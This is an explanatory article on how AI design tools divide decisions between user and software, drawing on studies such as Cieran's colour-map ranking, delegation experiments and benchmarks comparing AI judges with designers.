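# AI design tools: when users want the tool to decide and when they want control

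## What an AI design tool can decide and what it can leave to the user

An AI design tool is software that proposes, ranks, makes or edits designs such as charts, page layouts, images or mechanical parts. Some tools only suggest a font to go with a heading, while others turn a sentence of instruction into a finished poster. Users disagree about how much the software should decide. Some of that disagreement is real, but some arises because "how much" groups together decisions that a tool can take over one at a time.

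Suppose an analyst at a health agency has monthly asthma rates for forty districts and wants to show them as a heatmap, a grid in which each cell's colour represents a number. The analyst needs a colour map, a rule that assigns a colour to every value from the lowest to the highest. It might run from pale yellow to dark red, or through the whole rainbow. The choice matters because people are poor at judging quantities from colour. In the talk *Agency + Automation*, the computer scientist Jeffrey Heer (2021) ranked visual ways of showing proportions by how accurately people read them. Colour came last, behind position, length, slope, angle, area and volume.

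### Five decisions in one small job

Someone has to set the goal for a heatmap of district rates. Colours that make the worst districts stand out may be wrong for comparing March with April, and if readers need exact rates, the difficulty of reading them from colour is a reason to use a table instead. Someone also has to produce options, judge them against the goal, refine the most promising one and accept it for the published chart. In practice the order is looser, because seeing three candidates side by side may show the analyst that the goal was wrong.

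| Decision | The user makes it | The tool makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | The analyst writes down that readers must spot the worst districts | The software infers a purpose from the data and the request |
| Produce options | The analyst picks the end colours by hand | The software generates twenty colour maps |
| Judge them | The analyst tries each map on the real data | The software scores each map, by a rule about legibility or an estimate of the analyst's taste |
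| Refine one | The analyst shifts the dark end from red to brown | The software evens out the steps between colours |
| Accept it | The analyst presses "apply" | The software applies its top-scoring map and the chart goes out |

Any decision in the table can shift between the user and the tool without changing who makes the others. *Digital Collaborator* (2020), a system from Northeastern University and Georgia Tech, helps designers define the goal, meaning what a chart should let its readers do, before anyone picks a colour. Cieran, a tool for making colour maps, ranks candidates based on the user's choices between two at a time. *The impact of human-AI co-creation on perceived creativity in generative AI art*, a study of AI art, recommends that the software draft variants while the user keeps control of the concept, style, revisions and final selection. Even without AI, a spreadsheet with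 a default colour scale makes the last decision for users who never open the menu.

Design tools can automate different parts of the work, and automating more can make the user's part harder. Software that produces five hundred colour maps but doesn't help choose among them leaves the analyst with more to judge than before. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) makes the general point that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. In design, people usually shift from making things to judging them, which is a different skill.

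### Terms for who does what

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system that independently performs a function a human formerly carried out. The word "formerly" suits cockpits, where automated systems can be compared with how people used to do the work. For design tools, a better test is what the particular user would otherwise do or decide. If the analyst would have picked the end colours and the software picks them instead, that decision is automated.

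Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish delegation from consultation by who holds the decision. An analyst who asks for five colour maps, looks them over and picks the third has consulted the tool, while one who accepts the top suggestion without revising it has delegated. Both may end in one click on "apply", so they can't be distinguished in a usage log that records only the click. Biswas and colleagues also note that co-creative work, such as writing a text with an AI system, is a series of small decisions rather than a single handover. The same is true of designing a heatmap, where the analyst may delegate evening out the colour steps but then refuse to delegate the choice between red and blue.

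Control means the ways a user can set, change, reject or undo the tool's work, such as sliders, a text box or a "go back" button. Agency is the user's actual power to direct the work and its result. A tool can offer a lot of control but little agency. An analyst who sees that a map looks muddy, but doesn't know which of forty hue and lightness sliders would fix it, might have more agency with a single text box.

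Sense of agency is the user's feeling of directing the work, and it can be stronger or weaker than the user's actual agency. If the analyst drags a colour around for ten minutes while the software quietly snaps every choice to the nearest of three presets, the analyst may feel in control but have little influence on the result. If the analyst types "readers must find the worst five districts" and the software builds everything from that sentence, the analyst may feel like a bystander despite having determined the result.

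Interface designers have long cared whether users feel in control. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* traces this concern to one of the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's "golden rules" of interface design, based on the idea that users strongly want to feel in charge of a system. According to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on people working with automated systems, high automation can weaken this sense of agency, and people who feel less agency put in less effort and are less willing to accept the system's decisions. A weakened sense of agency also harms attention and memory, which people need when they check a machine's work.

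That checking is oversight, which means that a person examines the tool's work and has both the ability and the authority to correct or stop it. An analyst who may reject any colour map cannot usefully oversee the colours if they don't see that this one makes a rate of 8 per cent look the same as a rate of 12. A junior colleague who sees the problem but may not depart from the house style cannot usefully oversee them either.

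### Levels of automation, and the objection to them

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described a ten-level scale of automation. At the bottom, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests one option and carries it out if the person approves. One level up, the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At the top, the computer acts and ignores the person. On this scale, a design tool that recommends a colour map and waits for a click is in the middle, and one that recolours the chart unasked is near the top.

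Parasuraman and colleagues kept the levels but applied them separately to four stages of work: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system could be highly automated at one stage and barely automated at another. These stages are close to the five decisions in the heatmap job, but they don't include setting a goal. That matters little in air traffic control, where everyone agrees that aircraft should stay apart. It matters more in design. The analyst's colours, for example, have no agreed purpose, and much of the work is finding one.

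Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objected to the scale itself, because a single line from human control to computer automation implies that more automation always means less human control. He thought the four stages refined the scale but still implied that full automation was the goal. He proposed separate axes for human control and automation, so that a product can be high or low on each. A mousetrap is low on both. Airbags and pacemakers are high on automation and low on control, because there is no time for anyone to intervene. Playing the piano and baking are low on automation and high on control, and people like them that way because they enjoy doing these things themselves.

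Shneiderman is most interested in designs that combine high automation with high user control, and one of his examples is the phone camera. The software sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands. The screen previews the picture, and the user can zoom, turn off the flash, pick a portrait mode or crop the result afterwards. When the automatic focus settles on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user taps the person. A colour tool could work the same way. The analyst would drag the dark end of the scale to wherever it looks right, and the software would recompute every colour in between so that equal steps in the data still look equal.

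The camera shows that a product can combine automation with user control, but it is less clear how far this applies to other products. Shneiderman notes that researchers have yet to develop objective measures of control and automation, so placing a product on the two axes is a matter of judgement. Tapping the screen to refocus the camera works because anyone can see that the bush is sharp and the face is not. A colour map that hides the difference between two districts gives no such sign, so an analyst may not realise it needs fixing, even with all the controls to do so.

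The old single scale, on which more automation means less user control, still seems right for the decision to release a chart. Either the software sends the chart out when it finishes, or it waits for the analyst to accept it. Better interface design can make that acceptance quicker and better informed, but it cannot give both the software and the analyst the final decision.

### A description that both sides can edit

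Shneiderman credits Heer with showing how automation can support human control, an idea Heer (2019) sets out most fully in *Agency plus Automation*. Heer argues that researchers working on purely automated methods give up too easily on systems that enrich people's intellectual work instead of replacing it. Automated methods can be inaccurate or biased, and people who rely on them may stop engaging critically with the problem. But people working without automation state their intentions ambiguously, cannot keep up with large amounts of data, and give too much weight to whatever is in front of them.

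Heer proposes a shared representation, a description of the task that both the person and the software can read and change. The software adds predictions about what the person may want next. Either of them can change one part of the description and leave the rest alone, which is hard to do when a user asks for a chart in a chat and gets back a picture.

Voyager, a tool for exploring data through charts, is one of Heer's examples. Its shared representation is a short specification of which columns of the data appear in the chart and how. The user chooses some columns, which produces a first specification and chart. The software then lists related specifications, such as ones that add another column, discards the poor ones, and ranks the rest with a formal model of design guidelines and of how well people read different kinds of chart. The user sees the remaining suggestions as small charts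 and can open one, change it or ignore them all. Each suggestion is the same kind of specification as the user's own, so the user can still edit it after accepting it. The analyst's colour map could be one line in such a specification. The software could propose a new line, and the analyst could overwrite half of it without changing the rest of the heatmap.

In the 2021 talk, Heer reported that people using Voyager saw over four times as many combinations of variables as people using existing tools, and interacted with over twice as many. This is good evidence that the suggestions broadened the search, but weaker evidence that they led to better conclusions, since people can look at more charts without understanding them better.

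Another of Heer's cases, translation, bears more directly on how to divide a job. Professional translators who corrected a complete machine translation worked faster and produced better results than those who translated by hand. Translators using a different interface, which suggested phrases and adapted them as they typed, worked slightly slower than those correcting a full draft but produced even better translations. Both interfaces automated much of the job, but the translator came in at a different point, which was enough to trade some speed for quality. Some translators still disliked the help, and one complained that the machine put words in their head.

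The idea has since moved to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks of several steps by themselves. An agent could take the analyst's spreadsheet and return a finished heatmap, having made all five decisions. In *More Than "Means to an End"*, Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues (2026) argue that such systems should stop along the way to show their choices in a form that a non-programmer can judge and change. One of their examples, HACHI, builds medical prediction models from doctors' notes and lists in plain words the concepts each model relies on. In a project on brain injury, the team noticed that a model relied heavily on "brain bleed". That information existed only after the test the model was supposed to predict, so the team removed the contaminated cases and started again. Spotting the problem took medical knowledge but no programming. Sivaraman and colleagues say that the benefit is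 still difficult to measure in numbers, and their evidence comes from two systems that some of them had helped to build. A heatmap agent could similarly show the line "goal: compare months within each district", which would let an analyst who knows nothing about colour see that this was the wrong goal.

People using the same tool can differ in which of these decisions they want to keep. Voyager's users disagreed about its panel of suggested charts. One said it "accelerates exploration a lot", while another called the suggestions good but "spoiling", because "I start thinking less". Timing can also affect whether users want suggestions. Eric Horvitz had published principles in 1999 for when software should step in, but users of Wrangler, a data-cleaning tool that Heer also describes, still often ignored suggestions they hadn't asked for. They welcomed suggestions after they had made the first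 move.

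## A colour tool whose users asked for opposite things

Cieran ranks colour maps based on a user's choices between pairs. Some users wanted it to do more of the choosing, while others wanted to work on the colours directly. They disagreed about how much of the job the tool should do, whereas Voyager's users disagreed about a panel of suggestions they could ignore. *Cieran* (Hong, Sunberg and Szafir, 2024) describes the tool and its trial with scientists in enough detail to work out which decisions the software had already made when users asked it to do more or less of the work.

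### What a colour map has to get right

Cieran makes sequential colour maps, which run from light colours for low values to dark ones for high values. *Color Maker* (Salvi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual perceptual rules. Readers should be able to tell which of two colours represents the higher value without the legend. The colours should change smoothly, because a sudden jump looks like a boundary in the data. Equal steps in the data should look like equal steps in colour.

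Many colour maps obey all these rules, and an analyst's choice among them depends partly on taste and partly on context, such as a field's conventions or a company's brand. It also depends on the chart, because the size and arrangement of the coloured areas change how the colours look. Trying hundreds of maps on one chart takes a long time, and building a new map takes skill that few analysts have. Most people therefore pick from a small gallery or keep the default.

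### From one colour to a ranked list

Cieran runs inside Jupyter, a program in which analysts write code and see their charts on the same page. The user supplies a chart and a seed colour, meaning a colour they want in the colour map. Cieran takes 222 colour maps made by expert designers and adapts each one to the seed in two ways. One version rotates the whole map around the colour wheel until its hue matches the seed. The other keeps the designer's hues and matches only the seed's lightness and intensity.

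The software does this in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space. One axis is lightness, and the other two describe hue and intensity. The distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. A colour map is a curve through this space. Koop (2022), in lecture slides on visualisation, warns that CIELAB's distances assume a simple scene with each colour seen in isolation. A heatmap shows many colours side by side, which is a good reason to judge colour maps on the actual chart, as Cieran's users do.

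Cieran applies the perceptual rules to every colour map before the user sees it. The curve may only get darker as it goes, and the software smooths it and then evens out the steps between colours. Otherwise, if only 30 per cent of the visible change had happened halfway along the curve, a district in the middle of the data range would look much more like the lowest district than the highest. Cieran measures the visible change along the curve and gives the middle value the colour at which half of that change has happened. It spaces all 256 colours this way, and nothing the user chooses afterwards can undo this spacing.

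Next, the user sees the chart in two colour maps side by side and types 1 for the left one, 2 for the right one or 0 for no preference. The default is fifteen pairs. Ranking all 222 maps this way could take well over a thousand comparisons, so the software has to infer most of the order from a few answers. Estimating what someone likes from their choices is called preference learning.

To do so, Cieran reduces each colour map to nine numbers. Eight are distances from the curve to eight strong colours at the edge of the colour space, and the ninth describes how colour intensity changes with lightness. The user's taste is a list of nine weights, one for each number. The utility of a map, meaning how much the user should like it, is the sum of the nine numbers, each multiplied by its weight:

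R = θ · Φ

Φ stands for the map's nine numbers and θ for the user's nine weights. A user who strongly dislikes yellow and slightly likes blue might have a weight of 0.9 for distance from yellow and −0.1 for distance from blue. From these two distances alone, a map that lies 0.9 from yellow and 0.1 from blue has a utility of 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.8. One that lies 0.4 from yellow and 0.6 from blue has a utility of 0.36 − 0.06 = 0.3.

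People do not always pick the map with the higher utility, so Cieran uses a rule called softmax, which turns the two utilities into probabilities:

P(first) = e^0.8 / (e^0.8 + e^0.3) = 2.23 / (2.23 + 1.35) ≈ 0.62

The rule gives this user a 62 per cent chance of choosing the first map and a 38 per cent chance of choosing the one they like less. These chances depend only on the gap between the two utilities, which is 0.5 here. If the gap were 2, the chance of choosing the better-liked map would be 88 per cent.

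Cieran uses the rule in reverse to infer the weights from the user's choices. It starts by treating every combination of weights as equally likely, and each answer makes some combinations more likely than others. Suppose only two candidates were left: the weights above, and an opposite set that swaps the two utilities. If the user picks the first map, the chance that the weights above are right rises from 50 to 62 per cent. Five such answers in a row would bring it to 92 per cent, and a contrary answer would cancel just one of them. Typing 0 hardly changes anything, because at the setting Hong and colleagues use, the rule gives that answer a probability of about 0.5 per cent for this pair, almost the same as for two maps of equal utility.

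The software also picks each new pair to be informative. It looks for two sets of weights that both fit the answers so far but differ a lot, and shows the map that scores best under each. If the answers fit a preference for either pale greens or deep purples, the next pair will be a green map and a purple one.

After the last answer, Cieran scores all the expert designs with the weights it has learned and sorts them. It also builds a new map from pieces of the expert maps, using a grid of 512 colours and allowing a step from one colour to a darker one only if an expert's map already contains that step. A search program tries 10,000 routes from white to black in about four seconds, learning which steps tend to lead to high scores. Random routes reached an average best score of 0.550, and the program's were only 0.015 higher. The user then picks from the sorted list with a slider, with the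 new map and the best expert designs at the top.

### How well the ranking worked

Hong and colleagues tested Cieran on twelve social and physical scientists who already made charts in code. Two experts on colour maps had tried it first as pilot participants, and they are included in the interview findings but not in the statistics. Each scientist chose colours for a heatmap of made-up data, as if for a journal article. They did this three times, making fifteen comparisons each time. Each round used a seed colour from a set of ten, starting with the one closest to the scientist's favourite colour.

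Participants ended each round by ranking four maps instead of using the slider. The four were the new map and the experts' maps that Cieran had placed at the top, middle and bottom of its list. Participants preferred the new map and the top expert map to the other two. The estimates from all 36 rankings imply that a participant would prefer the new map to the middle one about 66 per cent of the time and to the bottom one about 94 per cent. The rankings showed no clear preference between the new map and the top expert map.

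Participants ranked the new map first in 12 of the 36 cases, only about three more than if the four maps had been ranked at random. The overall order is better evidence for Cieran, because it shows that fifteen quick answers were enough to tell maps a person would like from maps they wouldn't. But all four candidates came from Cieran, and nobody compared them with the map a scientist would have picked from a gallery in the same two minutes.

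The rankings also measure only how much participants liked the maps. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of preferences in infographics, distinguishes which design wins a head-to-head choice from how good a design is. No one in the Cieran study had to read a value off the heatmap, and three participants said that a map they liked might not work for everyone who had to read it. Cieran does not check whether colour-blind readers can use its maps, whereas ColorMaker, built by Salvi and colleagues, can. Hong and colleagues say that Cieran's algorithms "are not guardrails" and that users need to understand their own context.

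More recent work suggests that a few choices reveal less about a person when the designs are more complicated. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of AI-generated phone screens. On average, two people picked the same screen 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Software that used only other people's choices predicted a new person's choices with 61.1 per cent accuracy. Adding eight answers from that person raised the accuracy to only 62.1 per cent.

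Yet the method did well in a live test with 12 new users. The screens it selected won 60 per cent of their comparisons, compared with 51 per cent for screens that an AI model selected from the same candidates using each user's written description of their taste. So choices may contain information that people leave out when they describe what they like. For example, some users who said they preferred minimal screens picked denser ones when the extra information made browsing easier. But Peng and colleagues did not include a version that used only other people's choices, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the user's own eight answers. Cieran has no data from other users and has to learn everything from fifteen answers, but its task is easier because nine numbers describe a colour map far better than they would a phone screen.

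### Taste that formed during the choosing

Some of the scientists started with no particular taste in colour maps, and two of them, P1 and P7, had no experience with them. By the end, P1 said it was "very clear how color can work and how it can't", and P7 called the process educational. P6 had used multi-hued maps for astronomical data but had stated no preference. With the tool, P6 chose only subdued, low-contrast maps and found they liked simplicity. One of the experts, E2, spoke of "warming up" to certain colours. Hong and colleagues conclude that a tool like Cieran can help people develop a taste as well as find a design.

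That is good for the user, but the mathematics assumes one fixed set of weights from the first pair to the last. If a user comes to like purple halfway through, the early answers against purple still count in full, and the software treats their conflict with later answers as random error.

An experiment with snacks suggests that some choices that look like errors reflect changes in how much people value the options. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from 30 people who said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, up to three dollars, and then chose between pairs. They picked the snack they had priced higher only 64 per cent of the time. When the same pair came up twice, people were more likely to repeat their choice if little time had passed. The choices were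 easier to explain if each one was assumed to raise the value of the chosen snack by about 18 cents and lower the value of the rejected one by the same amount.

Psychologists have argued for years about whether choosing changes what people like. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, discuss a serious flaw that Chen and Risen found in the classic experiments. If someone rates two things equally and then picks one, the choice may reveal a preference that the first rating missed. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled experiments designed to avoid this flaw and still found that choosing changed people's preferences.

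The change may depend on who does the choosing. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes an experiment in which people chose between similar holiday destinations. They rated the destinations they chose more highly straight afterwards and three years later, but not when a computer had told them what to choose. If the same is true of colour maps, users who let the software choose may miss the stage at which P1 and P7 found out what they liked. Hong and colleagues did not check whether their participants' new tastes lasted.

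### More automation or more control

Participants disagreed about what a good colour map looks like. Seven people, including the expert E2, favoured vibrant or multi-hued maps, often because they found the data easier to read that way. Another seven, including the other expert, E1, avoided large changes of hue, which they thought could distract or overwhelm readers. They agreed on little except that low values should stand out from the white background.

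They also disagreed about the tool itself. In the table, P marks one of the twelve scientists and E marks one of the two pilot experts.

| Participant | Experience with colour maps | Doubt or request |
|---|---|---|
| E2 | Expert | Worried about their own biases; wanted more automation |
| P6 | Some, with astronomical data | Doubted that their choices were consistent; wanted more automation |
| P3, P9 | Unknown | Doubted that their choices were consistent; wanted more automation |
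| E1 | Expert | Wanted to adjust single colours and choose how the software blends between them |
| P8 | Unknown | Wanted to adjust single colours and choose how the software blends between them |
| P1 | None | Wanted to adjust single colours |
| P7 | None | Wanted to see all the ranked options before choosing |

The two experts wanted opposite things, and both participants with no experience wanted more control, so these people do not fit the expected pattern of beginners wanting help and experts wanting control. A larger study weakly supports this. In *MapColorAI* (2025), 60 people used an AI tool for colouring maps that lets users describe a mood in words, move sliders or edit single colours. The 30 who knew more about map colours rated its flexibility 4.20 out of 5 and the other 30 rated it 4.07, a difference that could easily be chance. These ratings do not establish how much control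 either group wanted, because people can find a tool flexible and still want it to decide more for them.

The Cieran study is too small to show how common each wish is. Hong and colleagues name four people on each side and place the other six on neither side. They relied on remarks people made during the sessions, so someone who never mentioned control might still have wanted it. They did not measure how much control each person wanted or let anyone try a version with more or less of it. The study also left out the slider, so P7 was asking for something the real tool already has. The remarks do show that people doing the same task with the same tool can want it changed in different directions.

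The requests concern different decisions, so those directions are not quite opposites. E2, P3, P6 and P9 had doubts about judging the candidates. E1, P1 and P8 wanted to refine the result, and P7 wanted a wider choice when accepting one. A single tool could rank the maps with less input from the user and then let the user edit the top-ranked one. Salvi and colleagues had already shown with ColorMaker that a tool can allow editing and still apply perceptual rules. Its users drag colours to roughly where they want them, and the software works out the rest of the map. If someone puts two clashing hues side by side, the software blends them or keeps only one, so users don't always get exactly what they asked for.

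More automation is harder to provide than an editor. The participants who wanted it suggested that the system could choose for them based on patterns in the data. But the system cannot tell from the data whether a reader will find several hues clear or overwhelming, and the participants split evenly on that. An AI model that chose between charts by looking at them would have the same problem. Bakshi, Wang and Shahid (2026), in *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference*, showed ten people 24 pairs of well-made charts and put the same pairs to five AI models, ten times each. Four of the models gave nearly the same answer each time they saw a pair, even where the people disagreed. Their answers were more uniform than the panel's on at least 21 of the 24 pairs. A predictor that matched the panel's real spread would be more uniform on only about 11. The fifth model varied more,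 but it often misidentified the chart type. All five are older than today's best models, and ten people is a small panel. Still, a user who relied on such a model's choice would not learn that other readers might have chosen differently.

For the participants who doubted their consistency, a different way of asking might help more than a tool that decides for them. Cieran's users could type 0 if they liked two maps equally, but had no way to say that they couldn't judge. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of asking for preferences, all with an "I don't know" option, on 360 people. It recommends having people rank several options at once and show how far apart they are. On a photo-colouring task, this produced results with higher estimated utility than choosing between pairs. But the estimate came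 from the same software that was learning the preferences, so it is not an independent measure of quality. Hong and colleagues had chosen pairs because earlier research on colour preferences found them the most reliable way to ask.

Cieran's mathematics also makes inconsistency less of a problem than P3, P6 and P9 feared. The choice rule allows for contradictory answers, and over fifteen pairs a few stray answers largely cancel out. The bias that worried E2 doesn't cancel out, because it pushes every answer the same way. If someone marks down green maps out of habit, the software will learn to rank green low, just as it would for someone with a good reason to avoid it.

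## Doubt about one's own ability to judge quality

Three of the scientists who tried Cieran wanted it to make more of the decisions because they doubted that their own choices were consistent. But delegating helps only if the tool would choose better than the user, even when the user has a poor eye for colour. Users usually have to guess how good they and the tool are at choosing.

### Trust against self-confidence

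In 1994 John Lee and Neville Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to an automatic controller. People's choices depended on how their trust in the automation compared with their self-confidence, meaning their estimate of how well they would do without it. Biswas and colleagues describe this as the classic view of delegation, in which people are more likely to rely on a system when they trust it more than they trust themselves.

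When users compare their own judgement with a tool's, they can be wrong about either. A person's self-confidence is well calibrated if it matches their performance, so that when they say they are 70 per cent sure, they are right about 70 per cent of the time. Suppose that the better of two colour maps is the one that helps more readers find the worst district, and that a tool picks the better map in 75 of 100 pairs. Three analysts know how accurate the tool is but misjudge their own accuracy.

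| Analyst | Picks the better map | Thinks they would pick it | What they do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 85 times in 100 | 65 times | Delegates | 75 right instead of 85 |
| Very overconfident | 60 times | 80 times | Decides alone | 60 right instead of 75 |
| Slightly overconfident | 60 times | 70 times | Delegates | 75 right, nothing lost |

An analyst who succeeds 60% of the time but believes the figure is 70% still correctly delegates to a tool that succeeds 75% of the time, because both figures are below the tool's. Misjudging one's own ability does harm only when it changes the decision about whether to delegate, and the loss is then the difference between the tool's real success rate and the person's. Someone almost as good as the tool can easily make the wrong decision, but loses little by it.

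In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) reviews experiments on how people rate themselves when they work with AI. In a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, those who overestimated themselves took too little of the AI's advice. In an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people who solved logic problems with a language model scored about 3 points above the norm but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Weak performers usually overestimate themselves the most, but this pattern flattened or disappeared among people using the model.

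Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence the AI expressed, and that the effect lasted after the AI was gone. A tool that presents its output confidently may therefore change how much users trust their own judgement as well as how much they trust the tool. These experiments did not involve design, where people may rate themselves differently.

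### How 240 people decided

Biswas and colleagues tested the comparison on 240 American adults, who made 7,200 decisions in total. Each person did ten rounds of three tasks: spotting grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. In every round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let an AI system answer. The researchers scripted the system to be right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures. After each round, participants saw the correct answer, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next one right and how confident they were in themselves.

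Both ratings predicted whether people then delegated. For someone with a 50 per cent chance of delegating, a 10-point higher belief in the AI would have put that chance at about 55 per cent, and 10-point higher self-confidence would have put it at about 46 per cent. The researchers' analysis shows that self-confidence still predicted delegation once they took beliefs about the AI into account, and somewhat more strongly than when they looked at self-confidence alone. This contradicts their introduction, which says it did not.

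Belief in the AI had a weight of 1.92, and self-confidence had a weight of −1.54. Each has a standard error of about 0.3, so they don't differ much in size. People who subtracted their self-confidence from their belief in the AI would give the two equal and opposite weights, and these weights are fairly close to that.

Participants changed their beliefs about the AI only about half as much as the evidence justified under Bayes' rule. To measure how firmly people held their beliefs, the researchers asked them at the start of each task what they would think after one right answer and after one wrong one. Suppose someone gives the AI a 50 per cent chance of being right and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers. Under Bayes' rule, one more correct answer should raise it by (1 − 0.5) / (9 + 1) = 0.05, to 55 per cent. With the smaller change seen in the study, this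 person would have ended up between 52 and 53 per cent.

Experience with the AI in one task seemed to carry over weakly to the next. People whose belief in the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. Some of this probably reflects personality, because certain people rate any AI highly. The link almost disappeared when the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, but that check can miss a real effect because each person supplied only two data points. The random order of the tasks allows a better check. Coming from a task where the AI was right 90 per cent of the time, rather than 30 per cent, raised a person's starting belief by an estimated 5 points.

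These people learned the right answer after every round, but someone choosing a poster seldom learns whether they chose well. Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) point out in *UI-Bench*, a comparison of AI website builders, that visual quality has no single correct answer to check against. Without feedback, a user's trust in a design tool may rest mostly on their attitude to machines in general. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a starting belief about 8 points higher, before the AI had answered anything.

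Self-confidence may also have a different effect without feedback. Its estimated effect on the first round of each task was small, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could have been zero or as large as in the whole experiment.

### Seeing, choosing and knowing the audience

Some judgements of design are better than others, even when there is no single right answer. An analyst picking colours for a chart that nobody else will see can hardly be wrong about which ones they like, but if forty district managers have to read the chart, the analyst can be wrong about what will work for those readers. "I can't judge this" can mean at least three things: that the user doesn't see the differences between designs, that they see them but choose inconsistently, or that they don't know what the audience needs. Each problem needs a separate test, and a person can pass one and fail another.

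One way to test whether someone sees differences is to show them pairs where the answer is known. For a heatmap, this could mean hiding the legend, pointing to two districts with rates of 8 and 12 per cent, and asking which is higher. *AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the look of whole web pages, using a method developed with professional designers. Software spoils a small part of each page, such as the spacing, typeface or alignment. There are thirteen kinds of flaw, some mild and some severe. The test is to identify the spoiled page when shown both versions in random order.

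Deng and colleagues ran this test on AI models, but it would work just as well on people. Someone who saw no difference would get about 10 of 20 pairs right, and would get 15 or more by luck only about 2 per cent of the time. If people also said how sure they were of each answer, the test would show whether their confidence matched their accuracy.

Showing the same pair again with the sides swapped tests whether a person or model judges consistently or simply favours one side. In *TASTE*, a dataset of designers' preferences, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) ran this test on six AI models that judged pairs of designs. The models picked the same side both times, and therefore a different design, in 44 to 87 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choice. People tend to repeat a recent choice, as in the snack experiment, so for them the second showing should come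 well after the first.

People who give inconsistent answers may be choosing between options they like almost equally, rather than judging poorly. The user in the worked example for Cieran had a 62 per cent chance of picking the map they liked better. If they saw that pair twice, their chance of giving the same answer both times would be 0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from random choice. With an 88 per cent chance of picking the better-liked map, it would be about 0.79. Repeating a question therefore reveals more about a person's judgement when the two options differ a lot.

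Another check, which doesn't require repeating any comparisons, is to look for loops in which someone prefers A to B and B to C but also C to A. No ranking fits such choices. Random answers produce a loop in a quarter of all sets of three options, on average. Zhu and colleagues found no loops in the choices of their ten professional designers, but the designers kept choosing until their ranking was settled, which may have removed some contradictions.

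Pooling answers, as Cieran does, also helps on a single pair. If the user with the 62 per cent chance of picking the map they like better answered five times, the majority answer would be that map about 72 per cent of the time, provided the answers were independent.

Asking people to predict how their audience will respond tests how well they know it. For example, an analyst could predict which of two heatmaps will let more managers find the worst five districts, and a few managers could then try both. Professional training helps less here than one might expect. Jung and colleagues had a panel of designers, web developers and researchers choose between pairs of websites. To keep personal taste out of the choice, they asked, "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" Even so, they warn that experts' taste only moderately matches what ordinary users find appealing.

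### How closely AI judges match designers

A user with any of these doubts still needs to know whether the tool's judgment is better than their own. Since there are no answers known to be correct, researchers usually compare AI judges with professional designers. In TASTE, two groups of five designers compared posters, logos, flyers and other graphics that four image generators had made from the same brief. They used nine criteria, such as typography, colour harmony and how well the text came out.

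The five designers often disagreed. They split three to two on 47 per cent of pairs and were unanimous on only 17 per cent. Overall, they agreed about as much as people do when they rank sushi or films. They agreed least about colour harmony and most about whether the generator rendered the requested text correctly.

Zhu and colleagues then gave the pairs to nine AI judges. Six were general models that can read images, and three were programs that other researchers had built to score pictures. The nine judges agreed with the majority of designers between 50 and 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The larger models did no better than the smaller ones, but the study did not include the strongest commercial models.

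Zhu and colleagues put the human benchmark at 74 per cent, the rate at which a single designer agrees with the majority. That number flatters the designers, because each one's own vote helps to make the majority. The published vote counts allow a fairer comparison, in which each designer tries to match the other four. When all five agree, the designer always matches. In a four-to-one split, four of the five match. In a three-to-two split, taking out one of the three leaves a tie, and taking out one of the two leaves a majority against them. If a tie counts as half a match, the result is:

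0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 ≈ 0.60

By this measure, a professional designer correctly predicts colleagues' taste only about 60 per cent of the time. The AI judges did worse, but the gap is much smaller than the 74 per cent figure implies. A small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on the designers' choices reached 61 per cent. However, it got about a third of the pairs wrong on which the designers all agreed, where errors are clearest.

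Stronger models do better, at least on web pages. Deng and colleagues tested seven leading models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When the models scored pages for their looks, their scores had a rank correlation of between 0.50 and 0.57 with designers' average scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. When shown a clean page beside a spoiled one, the best model identified the spoiled page 91 per cent of the time and the weakest 61 per cent. The best model specified exactly what was wrong and where in only 25 per cent of cases.

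How well the tool spots flaws depends heavily on how the user asks. When Deng and colleagues had two of the models score the clean and spoiled pages separately, the overall score did not change in about 85 per cent of cases. A user who wants help spotting flaws should therefore show the tool two versions side by side instead of asking for a mark out of five.

Agreement also depends on how hard the pairs are. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave five models 250 pairs, each with a good and a bad example. The models matched three human experts on 84 to 91 per cent of the visual pairs and on every pair of book, brand and technical designs. But the experts had been unanimous on 247 of the 250, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the pairs were too easy to measure taste.

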